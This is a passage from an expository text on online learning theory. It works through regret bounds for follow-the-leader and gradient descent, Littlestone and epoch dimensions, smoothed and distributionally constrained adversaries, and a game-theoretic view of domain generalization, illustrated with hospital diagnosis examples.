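This holds because $F_t(b_t)$ is the sum of $f_t(b_t)$, the learner's loss in round $t$, and $F_{t-1}(b_t)$, the best fixed total before that round. Subtracting $F_t(b_{t+1})$, the best fixed total after the round, leaves the learner's loss minus the increase in the best total. Over all the rounds, those increases add up to the comparator's loss. Each term in the sum is the old leader's total loss through round $t$ minus the new leader's.

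Now suppose that no loss has a slope steeper than $G$, and that every loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex. This means that it curves upward at least as fast as the parabola $\lambda b^2/2$. After $t$ rounds, $F_t$ curves at least $t$ times as fast. Let $d$ be the distance between $b_t$ and $b_{t+1}$. Since $b_t$ minimized the old total, only the new loss can make it worthwhile to move away, and it falls at a rate of at most $G$. Hence

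$$F_t(b_t)-F_t(b_{t+1})\le Gd-\frac{\lambda t}{2}d^2.$$

But $b_{t+1}$ minimizes $F_t$, so the left side is also at least $\lambda td^2/2$. Together the two inequalities give $d\le G/(\lambda t)$: by round 100, one new loss can move the leader only a hundredth as far as it could in round 1. And whatever $d$ is, the right side of the displayed inequality is at most $G^2/(2\lambda t)$. Adding up the rounds gives

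$$R_T\le\frac{G^2}{2\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1t\le\frac{G^2}{2\lambda}(1+\ln T).$$

In the running example, $\lambda=1$ and $G=2$. The sum of $1/t$ over 1000 rounds is about 7.5, so the bound is about 15. The bound also holds if the adversary mixes the two environments within a round, because a mixture has the same curvature and no steeper slopes.

For this example we can replace the inequality with an equation. Because the leader is the mean of the past outcomes, the regret equals $\sum_t f_t(b_t)/t$. A loss of 2 adds 1 to the regret in round 2 but would add only 0.004 in round 500. For the six rounds in the earlier table, the formula gives $0.50+2.00/2+0.50/3+0.89/4+0.50/5+0.72/6$, which matches the 2.11 found there.

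Without curvature, the leader's shortfall need not shrink. In the guessing game, the old leader makes one more mistake than the new one in every odd round, however long the game has lasted. These extra mistakes account for the regret of 500 found earlier.

### Gradient descent on any convex loss

Gradient descent needs only convexity. Let $g_t$ be the slope of $f_t$ at $b_t$. The learner moves to $b_t-\eta g_t$, or to the nearest allowed point if that lies outside the set. For any fixed comparator $b$, the new squared distance satisfies

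$$(b_{t+1}-b)^2\le(b_t-b)^2-2\eta\,g_t(b_t-b)+\eta^2g_t^2.$$

Convexity guarantees that $f_t(b_t)-f_t(b)\le g_t(b_t-b)$. So a round in which the learner does much worse than the comparator also brings the learner closer to it. This cannot happen very often, because the distance starts at no more than the diameter $D$ of the set and cannot fall below zero. Adding the inequalities over all rounds gives

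$$R_T\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2},$$

which equals $DG\sqrt T$ when $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$. The argument is the same in any number of dimensions.

In the running example $D=2$ and $G=2$, so the bound for 1000 rounds is about 126, compared with 15 for follow-the-leader. The larger bound holds for every convex loss on the interval with slopes up to 2, including straight lines. Part of the difference comes from the step size. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.032, the learner moves about 3% of the way toward the latest outcome in every round. If the step in round $t$ were $1/t$ instead, gradient descent would compute the running mean and so match follow-the-leader exactly.

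Both bounds are for the worst-case sequence, and recent algorithms have smaller bounds on easier sequences. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) replaces $\sqrt T$ with $1+\sqrt{\Delta}$, up to factors that depend on the set and the slopes. Here $\Delta$ is the best fixed predictor's total loss minus the sum of the lowest possible losses in each round. The algorithm does not require $\Delta$ or $T$ as input. In the running example, $\Delta$ is 500 for an even split of A and B, 180 for 900 rounds of A and 100 of B, and zero for A alone.

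Difficulty can also be measured by how much the losses change from one round to the next. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, use the sum of the squared changes in gradient, $V^{\text{grad}}$. Each switch between A and B adds 4, so a stream that switches five times in 1000 rounds has $V^{\text{grad}}=20$, while strict alternation gives nearly 4000. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{V^{\text{grad}}}$ for smooth convex losses and $\log V^{\text{grad}}$ for strongly convex ones, and the same algorithm works for both without the user specifying which kind applies. For a hospital whose patients change only occasionally, this kind of bound is more relevant than one designed for adversarial data in every round.

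### What random labels force on any learner

A simple adversary shows that no algorithm can beat $\sqrt T$ in the guessing game. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each outcome and ignores the learner.

Every learner then expects $T/2$ mistakes. Let $S$ be the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The better constant predictor makes $(T-|S|)/2$ mistakes, so the expected regret is

$$\frac T2-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{T-|S|}{2}\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}|S|}{2}.$$

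It remains to show that $|S|$ is typically of order $\sqrt T$. Since $S$ is a sum of $T$ independent terms, each $+1$ or $-1$, we have $\mathbb{E}[S^2]=T$ and $\mathbb{E}[S^4]=3T^2-2T$. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}|S|\ \ge\ \frac{(\mathbb{E}[S^2])^{3/2}}{(\mathbb{E}[S^4])^{1/2}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac T3}.$$

The expected regret is therefore at least $0.28\sqrt T$. Since this is an average over all sequences, every learner must have at least this much regret on some sequence. For large $T$, the exact value of $\mathbb{E}|S|/2$ is close to $0.4\sqrt T$, which is Cover's figure, or 12.6 in 1000 rounds.

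The same idea gives a lower bound close to the exponential weights bound. Suppose ten predictors also guess at random. Over 1000 rounds, each makes 500 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8, but the best of the ten makes about 24 fewer on average. The learner cannot identify that predictor in advance, so its expected regret is about 24, and the minimax regret for ten predictors lies between 24 and the exponential weights bound of 34. The ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as $N$ and $T$ grow. For convex losses, the adversary can choose randomly in each round between the linear losses $2b$ and $-2b$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. This forces a regret of about 50 in 1000 rounds, compared with the upper bound of 126.

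Fair coin tosses force much less regret when the loss is curved. In the running example, choosing between A and B with a fair coin forces an expected regret of only one half, however many rounds there are. The best fixed $b$ is the mean outcome, which is close to zero after many tosses, and a parabola is almost flat near its minimum. The adversary can force more regret by first drawing the probability of A uniformly between 0 and 1, then tossing a coin with that bias in every round. Even a learner that knew this procedure would have to estimate the probability, and its expected regret would be one third of $1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1{T+1}$, or about 2.5 for 1000 rounds. That is well below 15, but it also grows as $\log T$.

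| Type of loss | Learner | Regret at most | Minimax regret for T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1, N predictors | Exponential weights | $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ | 24 to 34 for N = 10 |
| Log loss, N predictors | Bayesian mixture | $\ln N$ | At most 2.3 for N = 10 |
| Convex, slopes up to G, diameter D | Gradient descent | $DG\sqrt T$ | 50 to 126 for D = G = 2 |
| λ-strongly convex, slopes up to G | Follow-the-leader | $\frac{G^2}{2\lambda}(1+\ln T)$ | 2.5 to 15 in the running example |

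Yu and Zhao list $\sqrt T$ as the best achievable order of regret for convex losses and $(\log T)/\lambda$ for strongly convex ones. Better algorithms can therefore improve the constants or reduce regret on easy sequences, but they cannot lower these rates in the worst case.

### A guarantee without assumptions

These bounds hold even on sequences with nothing to learn, which appears to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (2021) restates these theorems in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. For a broad range of losses, the distribution of an algorithm's errors on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, is the same for every algorithm. If one algorithm beats another on some targets, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

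The guessing game shows how both results can be true. Over all $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, every learner averages 500 mistakes and the better constant averages 487.4, so every learner, including follow-the-leader, has an average regret of 12.6. The choice of algorithm can change only how the regret is spread over the sequences. Follow-the-leader has a regret of 500 if the outcomes alternate starting with 1, and zero if they alternate starting with 0. Cover's method spreads the regret evenly, with 12.6 on every sequence, which lowers the worst case without changing the average.

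The guarantee needs no assumption about the data because it is relative to the comparison class. Low regret implies low loss only if some predictor in the class does well, and no theorem can ensure that one will. The better constant errs in under 40% of the rounds on fewer than one in a billion of the $2^{1000}$ sequences. On nearly all the others, a learner that keeps up with it does about as well as a coin toss. Anyone who expects a low-regret learner to do better is assuming that the real data belong to the rare sequences that suit the class.

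Wolpert gives an example in which cross-validation, ordinarily good practice, fails. Cross-validation tests several methods on held-out data and picks the one with the fewest errors. A perverse rival picks the one with the most. On constant targets, with one method that predicts the more common past outcome and another that predicts the rarer one, the rival is always wrong. The no free lunch theorems imply that under some other distribution of targets the rival beats chance and cross-validation does worse than chance. In a reply, *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz accepts the example but observes that regret bounds cover only methods whose predictions the learner can see. If the rival is added to the pool, the learner will soon do about as well as the rival.

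### Do regret bounds justify induction?

David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction, the projection of past patterns into the future, by its past success, because that argument is itself inductive. Schurz tries to avoid this circularity in two steps. First, exponential weighting of all accessible methods, including clairvoyance, does nearly as well as the best of them on every sequence, and the proof assumes nothing about the future. Second, inductive methods happen to have the best record so far, so the weighting now favors them.

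*The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg) suggests that this may be as close to a justification as we can get, but narrows the conclusion. Science must be far ahead of its rivals, or their combined weight could exceed its own. Even then, the argument supports following science only for now, since a rival might later take the lead. The argument also depends on which methods are in the pool, and people keep proposing new ones. Schurz has a version of the argument for growing pools, provided that they grow more slowly than exponentially.

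Wolpert rejects the argument because regret bounds compare algorithms with each other on each sequence, whereas conventional Bayesian decision theory ranks them by expected loss. On that view, the comparison gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. He also objects that, unlike the algorithms, scientists rarely revise their theories after every observation.

Schurz answers that weighting all sequences equally is itself a prior belief that gives zero probability to the infinite sequences on which learning would help. Wolpert denies that the theorems treat this prior as true, and notes that weighting all priors equally leads to the same result. Schurz regards that as another uniform prior, over priors instead of sequences.

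Schurz seems right that nobody has to accept equal weighting. But rejecting it leaves open which prior to hold instead, and we can't derive one from the regret bound. The bound is a reason to use exponential weights only for someone who cares about worst-case performance relative to the pool.

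## Which sets of predictors allow such a guarantee?

The bounds so far require either a finite set of predictors or a loss that is convex in the predictor's parameters. Many sets of diagnostic rules meet neither condition. For example, if a rule flags every patient whose lab value is at or above a cutoff, its loss on each patient jumps between 0 and 1 as the cutoff passes that patient's value.

When the predictors are yes-or-no rules, each round begins with an input $x_t$. The learner predicts 0 or 1 and then sees the correct label $y_t$. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best rule in a class $\mathcal{H}$. Whether regret can be sublinear depends on the class and on how freely the adversary can choose the inputs.

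### Cutoffs between 0 and 1

Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain every rule that predicts 1 when $x\ge\theta$ and 0 otherwise, for cutoffs $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose one of these rules labels every patient correctly, so the comparator makes no mistakes.

If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, learning is easy. The learner can set its cutoff at the lowest value labeled 1 so far, and predict 0 until it has seen a label of 1. It errs in round $t$ only if the new value is labeled 1 and is lower than every earlier value with that label. All orders of the first $t$ values are equally likely, so the chance of this is at most $1/t$. Over 1000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most $1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1{1000}$, or about 7.5.

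An adversary that picks the inputs can force a mistake in every round. It first presents $x_1=1/2$ and chooses the label that the learner did not predict. If that label is 1, the true cutoff is at most $1/2$, and the adversary presents $1/4$ next. If it is 0, the true cutoff is above $1/2$, and the adversary presents $3/4$. Each round of this binary search halves the interval that contains the cutoff but never empties it, so after 1000 rounds the learner has made 1000 mistakes and some cutoff has made none. A learner that randomizes still makes 500 mistakes on average if the adversary chooses the labels by tossing a fair coin.

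The search can continue indefinitely only if inputs have unlimited precision. If the laboratory reports whole numbers from 1 to 1023, there are only 1024 different cutoffs, and the search ends after ten rounds. Limited precision helps less when a rule has many parameters. There are $2^{3200}$ linear rules with 100 weights of 32 bits each. A majority vote among the rules that have been right so far then has a mistake bound of 3200, which guarantees nothing over 1000 rounds.

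### Shattered sets and shattered trees

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how hard a class is to learn from independent data. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them, some predictor in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Cutoffs can give a single input either label, but no cutoff gives 1 to the lower of two inputs and 0 to the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear rules on $d$ measurements have VC dimension $d+1$.

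The Littlestone dimension measures how hard a class is to learn against an adversary, and it uses trees in place of sets. Each internal node of a tree holds an input and has two branches, labelled 0 and 1, so the next input can depend on the labels so far. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some predictor in the class gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken there. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. It is infinite for cutoffs, because they shatter the tree with $1/2$ at the root, $1/4$ and $3/4$ below it, and so on, at any depth.

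The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because we can turn a shattered set into a shattered tree by placing each of its inputs at all the nodes of one level. It is also at most $\log_2|\mathcal{H}|$, and it can be far smaller. Suppose there are a million patients and a million rules, each of which flags only one patient, different for each rule. A learner that predicts 0 until its first error makes at most one mistake, and the Littlestone dimension is 1.

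Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, proved that if some predictor in a finite class is perfect, the best deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes equals the Littlestone dimension of the class. The adversary forces that many mistakes by following a path down a shattered tree and choosing the opposite of the learner's prediction at each node.

Littlestone's learner keeps the predictors that agree with the labels so far. When an input arrives, it splits them into those that predict 0 and those that predict 1, and follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension $k$ as the whole set, because joining their trees under the new input would give a shattered tree of depth $k+1$. So if the learner is wrong, the remaining group has dimension at most $k-1$. The same argument works for infinite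 sets of predictors.

### When no predictor is perfect

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, extended the theory to data that no predictor in the class fits perfectly. They replace the class with a finite pool of experts and run exponential weights on the pool. Let $L$ be the Littlestone dimension and $h$ any predictor in the class. If $h$ supplied the labels, Littlestone's algorithm would err in at most $L$ rounds. An expert that runs this algorithm but reverses its prediction in exactly those rounds would agree with $h$ throughout. Nobody knows the rounds in advance, so the pool has one expert for every set of at most $L$ rounds, or about $T^L$ experts in all. The exponential weights bound then becomes

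$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,L\,T\ln T}.$$

For 1000 rounds this is 59 if $L=1$ and 131 if $L=5$.

The adversary can force regret by walking down a shattered tree and playing the coin-tossing game from the previous section for $T/L$ rounds at each node. Some predictor in the class gives the more common label at every node on this path, so the expected regret is at least $\sqrt{LT/8}$, which is 11 and 25 in the two cases.

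*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the factor $\ln T$ from the upper bound, so minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{LT}$. The proof concerns sampling from a stream in which an adversary picks each item after seeing which earlier items entered the sample. A sample of fixed size can represent the stream accurately on every set in a family exactly when the family has a finite Littlestone dimension.

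If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the adversary can use a tree of depth $T$ to force regret proportional to $T$. Cutoffs and linear rules in any number of variables have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret for them on every sequence.

Ben-David and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting the comparator's mistakes more strictly. They scale the inputs and weights to length at most 1, and count a linear rule as wrong whenever its score is within a margin $\mu$ of zero, even if its prediction is correct. The relevant dimension is then at most $1/\mu^2$, however many measurements there are. With $\mu=0.1$ and 100,000 rounds, the learner's mistakes exceed the comparator's count by at most about 7600, or 0.076 per round. This bound is useful if some linear rule separates most patients by more than the margin, but it is weaker than a regret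 bound because the comparator's count includes correct predictions close to the boundary.

### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

Binary search depends on placing each input inside a shrinking gap. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an adversary that instead picks a distribution each round, from which the input is drawn at random. The distribution must be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs has more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under the uniform distribution. The adversary still sees all previous rounds, and the labels can be arbitrary. With $\sigma=0.1$, it can give an interval of width 0.001 a probability of at most 0.01. Once the search has narrowed the cutoff to such an interval, at most one input in a hundred is expected to fall there.

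This restriction brings back the VC dimension. If it is $d$, some learner has regret of at most order

$$\sqrt{Td\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}+d\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

up to smaller logarithmic factors. There are also classes for which no learner can do much better.

The proof replaces the adversary's inputs with uniform ones. Take $k$ uniform draws from the whole space in each round. If the adversary's input is uniform on a set that covers a share $\sigma$ of the space, we can use one of the draws that landed in that set, since it has the same distribution. The probability that no draw lands there is $(1-\sigma)^k$. Over 1000 rounds with $\sigma=0.1$ and $k=150$, all of the adversary's inputs are among the 150,000 uniform draws, except with a probability of less than 1 in 7000. The learner can therefore run exponential weights on a finite grid of cutoffs. Any cutoff makes the same predictions as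 the nearest one on the grid except in a narrow interval, which contains few of the uniform draws and so few of the adversary's inputs.

Medical data would need a non-uniform base distribution, which later work allows. If the base is an even mixture of ten known hospitals, an adversary limited to mixtures of those hospitals is smooth with $\sigma=1/10$, because no mixture can make any kind of patient more than ten times as common as in the base. A new hospital is harder to cover. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify an image's hospital almost every time, so images from different hospitals probably overlap very little in their details. A base distribution made from two hospitals could therefore give almost no weight to images from a third.

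### Which restrictions are enough?

In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) let the adversary choose each round's input distribution from an arbitrary but fixed family. An input can cause a mistake if, for each of the two labels, some predictor that fits the past data gives the input that label. It can start a chain of two mistakes if, whichever label it gets, some distribution in the family still has probability at least $\epsilon$ of producing an input that can cause another mistake. Longer chains are defined recursively in the same way. Sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary is possible exactly when, for every $\epsilon>0$, there is a limit to the length of these chains.

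For cutoffs, a family that contains the uniform distribution on every short interval fails this test, because one of those intervals always fits inside the remaining gap. For linear rules, it is enough to project the inputs onto every line and check whether cutoffs are learnable on each. A single algorithm then works for every family that passes, without knowing which family the adversary is using.

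A stronger requirement is that the family should make every class of finite VC dimension learnable. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, prove that this happens exactly when there is a base distribution $\mu_0$ such that every distribution $\mu$ in the family satisfies

$$\mu(A)\le\rho(\mu_0(A))\quad\text{for every set of inputs } A,$$

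where $\rho$ is a fixed function that tends to zero as its argument does. Ordinary smoothness is the case $\rho(z)=z/\sigma$.

If the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, each with probability at least some fixed $\epsilon$ under a distribution in the family. The adversary can order these regions and run binary search on them, which forces a number of mistakes proportional to $\epsilon T$. Infinitely many hospitals, each with images unlike all the others, would violate the condition. Some class of VC dimension 1 would then be unlearnable, although the class that a hospital actually uses might still be learnable.

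### Ordinary inputs with adversarial labels

Hybrid learning restricts the inputs further, to independent draws from one unknown distribution, but leaves the labels unrestricted, so an adversary can decide the losses. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, motivate this setting with cases where the inputs follow a stable pattern but strategic actors influence the labels. In a hospital, the patient population might stay the same while the criteria for recording a diagnosis change.

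Regret of order $\sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})}$, up to logarithmic factors, was already known to be possible here, but only with methods that worked through enormous lists of predictors. Okoroafor and colleagues give an efficient method for the case where the adversary must choose its labels from a known class of functions. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) removes that restriction for yes-or-no predictions. Each round, the learner adds fresh random noise to the losses at all past inputs and runs ERM once. Its regret depends on how often the nearly best predictors disagree on the next input, which past inputs help to estimate because they come from the same distribution.

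The best earlier efficient method against unrestricted adaptive losses had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, so the improvement is large in the long run. But the new bound includes a factor of $(\ln T)^2$, which is about 190 for a million rounds.

For log loss, regret can grow much more slowly. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2026) gives expected regret of order $(d+1)\log T$ for predictors based on partitions of the inputs with VC dimension $d$. These hybrid results all require the input distribution to stay the same, so they do not apply to software that moves to a hospital with different patients.

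### A fixed rule and a limited number of shifts

Moving between hospitals is closer to the opposite case, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, study this case when the changes are abrupt and limited in number. They assume that one rule in $\mathcal{H}$ labels all the data correctly, so the best fixed predictor makes no mistakes and the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. The adversary divides the $T$ rounds into at most $n$ epochs, so the distribution shifts at most $n-1$ times. At the start of each epoch, it chooses the epoch's length and any input distribution, based on everything that has happened so far. The inputs within the epoch are drawn independently from that distribution. The learner need not know when a shift occurs.

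The epoch dimension $\mathrm{ED}_n(\mathcal{H})$ measures how many mistakes this adversary can force, up to a logarithmic factor. Its definition uses a tree with $n$ levels, one for each epoch. Each node holds a batch of inputs, possibly empty, and has a branch for every way of labeling the batch. The inputs in a batch can therefore depend on the labels of earlier batches but not on one another's labels. The class shatters the tree if, for every path, some predictor in the class gives all the labels along it. The epoch dimension is the largest $N$ for which the class shatters a tree with exactly $N$ inputs on every path. With one epoch it is the VC dimension, and with enough epochs it reaches the Littlestone dimension.

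For cutoffs, $\mathrm{ED}_n=n$. A batch can hold only one input because cutoffs cannot shatter two inputs, and the adversary can always choose the midpoint of the remaining interval.

For linear rules on $d$ measurements (half-spaces), $\mathrm{ED}_n=dn+1$, because the first batch can hold $d+1$ inputs but each later one can hold only $d$. In the plane, if an input labeled 1 lies inside the triangle formed by three new inputs, any linear rule that labels all three corners 0 also labels that input 0, so the remaining rules do not shatter the corners. Other arrangements of three new inputs rule out some other labeling. Two new inputs on a possible boundary line can still be labeled in all four ways by shifting or rotating the line slightly. Each labeling leaves a range of possible lines, so the adversary can repeat the step in the next epoch.

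What the learner has learned remains true after a shift. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all possible labelings of $d$ inputs, the epoch dimension is $d$ for any number $n$ of epochs, because the adversary can ask about each input only once. If the labeling rule could change with each epoch, the dimension would be $nd$.

### How many mistakes the shifts can force

Every learner, even one that knows when the shifts occur, can be made to expect at least

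$$\frac{1-1/e}{2}\,\min(T,\mathrm{ED}_n(\mathcal{H}))$$

mistakes, where the constant is about 0.32. The adversary walks down a shattered tree and labels each batch by tossing fair coins. A batch of $a$ inputs becomes an epoch of $a$ rounds, with each round's input drawn uniformly from the batch. The learner has a 50% chance of error whenever an input appears for the first time, and on average at least a share $1-1/e$ of the batch appears. For a linear rule on 100 measurements and five epochs, the dimension is 501, so the adversary can force about 158 mistakes in 1000 rounds. Without any shifts, the corresponding figure is 32.

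Aberlé and colleagues also construct a learner that expects at most

$$12\,(1+\ln T)\,\mathrm{ED}_n(\mathcal{H})$$

mistakes without knowing $n$ or the times of the shifts. If it knows both $n$ and when each epoch begins, the factor in front of the dimension falls to $2+\ln T$.

This learner extends Littlestone's algorithm. For each of the two possible labels of a new input, it computes the epoch dimension that would remain for later epochs. If the two values differ, it predicts the label that leaves the larger one, so an error reduces the remaining dimension by at least 1. If they are equal, it uses a method designed for independent data, which works well because the labelings still under consideration form a simple class. The class is simple because, if its labelings could shatter a large batch and still leave a large dimension for later epochs, adding that batch above the later tree would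 produce a tree larger than the epoch dimension allows.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the remaining dimension falls during an epoch. The chance of an error on a tie in the epoch's $m$th round is then at most $\mathbb{E}[\Delta]/m$. Summing $1/m$ over the rounds gives the logarithm, and the sum of $\Delta$ over all epochs is at most $\mathrm{ED}_n$.

To handle unannounced shifts, the learner runs a copy of this algorithm for every possible starting round and number of remaining epochs. It combines the copies with fixed share, a version of exponential weights that redistributes a little of the weight evenly after each round, so a copy that starts doing well late in the run can gain weight quickly.

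For cutoffs, no learner can avoid the logarithm. The adversary picks the true cutoff at random and, in each epoch, draws inputs uniformly from the gap that still contains it. Each epoch then repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, and the learner makes at least $\tfrac12\ln\frac{k+2}{2}$ expected mistakes in an epoch of $k$ rounds. Over five epochs of 200 rounds, this lower bound adds up to about 11.5, although the epoch dimension is only 5.

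The general upper bound for this case is 475, or 45 if the learner knows $n$ and the times of the shifts. The simple learner from the start of the section does better without knowing either. In the $m$th round of an epoch, it errs only if the new value is the lowest value labelled 1 so far in the epoch, which has a probability of at most $1/m$. Its expected number of mistakes over five epochs and 1000 rounds is therefore at most about 29. For the linear rule on 100 measurements, both general bounds exceed 1000, so they guarantee nothing over 1000 rounds. The general learner must also compute epoch dimensions as it runs, and Aberlé and colleagues leave open for which classes this can be done efficiently.

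These results suit software that moves between a few hospitals, each with a stable set of patients. They suit gradual drift less well, because a distribution that changes every round starts a new epoch every round. A bigger limitation is that they require a perfect predictor, while real diagnoses contain errors and real classes are only approximations. Without a perfect predictor, a shift in the inputs alone can change which predictor is best. For example, a straight boundary that approximates a curved one well for one hospital's patients may fit another's poorly.

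## What if the test distributions are built from known environments?

Rosenfeld and colleagues base a theory of domain generalization on adversaries like the one in the previous section, which can only mix the patients of ten known hospitals. Every test distribution is a reweighting of environments on a fixed list, and the learner may know the list. Even with this restriction, regret grows at the same rate as it does against arbitrary strongly convex losses.

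### The domain generalization game

The list has $E$ environments, and environment $e$ has risk $R_e(b)$, where $b$ stands for the learner's parameters. The loss is strongly convex in $b$. The learner's set $\mathcal{B}$ is convex and contains the best predictor for every mixture of the environments. The order of play is the same as before, but the adversary can no longer pick any loss function it likes. It picks a weight $\lambda_{t,e}$ for each environment, with the weights summing to 1, and the loss function for the round is

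$$f_t(b)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(b).$$

The list of environments only limits what the adversary can do, and the learner has not trained on those environments when the game starts. We represent a developer who has data from ten hospitals and moves on to an eleventh by letting the adversary play each of the ten once at the beginning.

Rosenfeld and colleagues speak of interpolation when no weight is negative. The test distribution is then a mixture, in which a share $\lambda_e$ of the patients comes from environment $e$. Its risk is the same weighted sum of the environments' risks, because the weights can move outside the average over patients. If $p_e(z)$ is the probability density of patient record $z$ in environment $e$, then

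$$\int \ell(b,z)\sum_e\lambda_e\,p_e(z)\,dz=\sum_e\lambda_e\int\ell(b,z)\,p_e(z)\,dz=\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(b).$$

For example, if 30% of the patients come from a hospital where the error rate is 10% and the rest from one where it is 20%, the overall error rate is 17%.

Extrapolation lets the weights fall as low as $-\alpha$, for some fixed $\alpha>0$, as long as they sum to 1. The idea comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which aims to protect a predictor against a wider range of shifts than mixtures cover. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 20% at another, and the hospitals are otherwise alike. Weights of 2 and $-1$ then describe a hospital where 40% have it, which could exist even though no mixture of the first two could produce it.

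Other weighted combinations don't correspond to any possible population. If a kind of image makes up 1% of the first hospital's data and 3% of the second's, the same weights give it a probability of $-1\%$. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore define extrapolation as a reweighting of the risks, which is possible even when no matching population exists.

In the two-environment example, weights of 2 on A and $-1$ on B give

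$$2\cdot\frac{(b-1)^2}{2}-\frac{(b+1)^2}{2}=\frac{(b-3)^2}{2}-4.$$

This is the loss in an environment where the outcome is always $+3$, apart from the constant, which cancels out of regret. Extrapolation has moved the target from 1 to 3 without changing the curvature.

### Mixtures still force logarithmic regret

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns interpolation. Suppose every environment's risk has curvature between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ in every direction. Define

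$$g=\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_e\lambda_e\nabla R_e(b)\Big\|,$$

where the maximum is over mixtures. This is the gradient size that the adversary can always force: wherever the learner is, some mixture has a slope of at least $g$ there. The minimax regret then satisfies

$$V_T>\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\ln T.$$

The proof bounds what one more round adds. Let $b^*$ be the leader after $t-1$ rounds. Since the total past loss has curvature at most $(t-1)\sigma_{\max}$, a comparator at distance $d$ from $b^*$ gives up at most $(t-1)\sigma_{\max}d^2/2$ on the past rounds. The adversary has a reply to anything the learner does:

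- If $b_t$ is far from $b^*$, the adversary plays the average of its past mixtures, which is itself a mixture. The best predictor for it is $b^*$, so the learner loses more than $b^*$ does by at least $\sigma_{\min}/2$ times the squared distance between them.
- If $b_t$ is close to $b^*$, the adversary plays a mixture whose slope at $b_t$ is at least $g$. A comparator slightly downhill from $b^*$, by a step proportional to $1/t$, gains more on the new loss than it gives up on the past.

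The two cases are separated by a squared distance of $g^2/(8t\sigma_{\max}^2)$. In both cases, round $t$ adds at least $g^2\sigma_{\min}/(16\sigma_{\max}^2t)$ to the regret. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds exceeds $\ln T$, so the total regret is at least $g^2\sigma_{\min}\ln T/(16\sigma_{\max}^2)$.

Follow-the-leader achieves the same rate. A mixture of risks with curvature at least $\sigma_{\min}$ also has curvature at least $\sigma_{\min}$, so the earlier bound for strongly convex losses applies. Since follow-the-leader is repeated ERM, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation. Even a learner that knows every environment in advance cannot do better than logarithmic regret. The lower bound depends on how far apart the environments' gradients are, and the number of environments does not appear in it.

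"Optimal" here refers only to the rate. In the two-environment example, the slopes are $b-1$ in A and $b+1$ in B. The larger absolute slope is $1+|b|$, which is smallest at $b=0$, so $g=1$. Both curvatures are 1. At $T=1000$, the lower bound is $\ln(1000)/16$, or about 0.43, while the upper bound for follow-the-leader is about 15. The adversary can force a regret of 0.5 in the first round, which the theorem's lower bound does not exceed until about round 3000. The random adversary described earlier forces about 2.5 in 1000 rounds. If no slope exceeds $G$, the upper bound is roughly $8(G/g)^2(\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min})^2$ times the lower one, so another algorithm could beat ERM by a large constant factor without contradicting the theorem.

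If the environments share a best predictor, every slope is zero at that predictor, so $g=0$ and the theorem guarantees only that regret under optimal play is not negative. A learner that knows the environments can play the shared predictor in every round and have no regret. ERM finds it after one round, because every mixture has the same minimizer. Much domain generalization research aims to find a predictor that is best in every environment, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to think that learning is hard when one exists. When the environments nearly agree, the bound is small. If the two laboratories' instruments were off by 0.1 instead of 1, $g$ would be 0.1 and the bound would shrink by a factor of 100.

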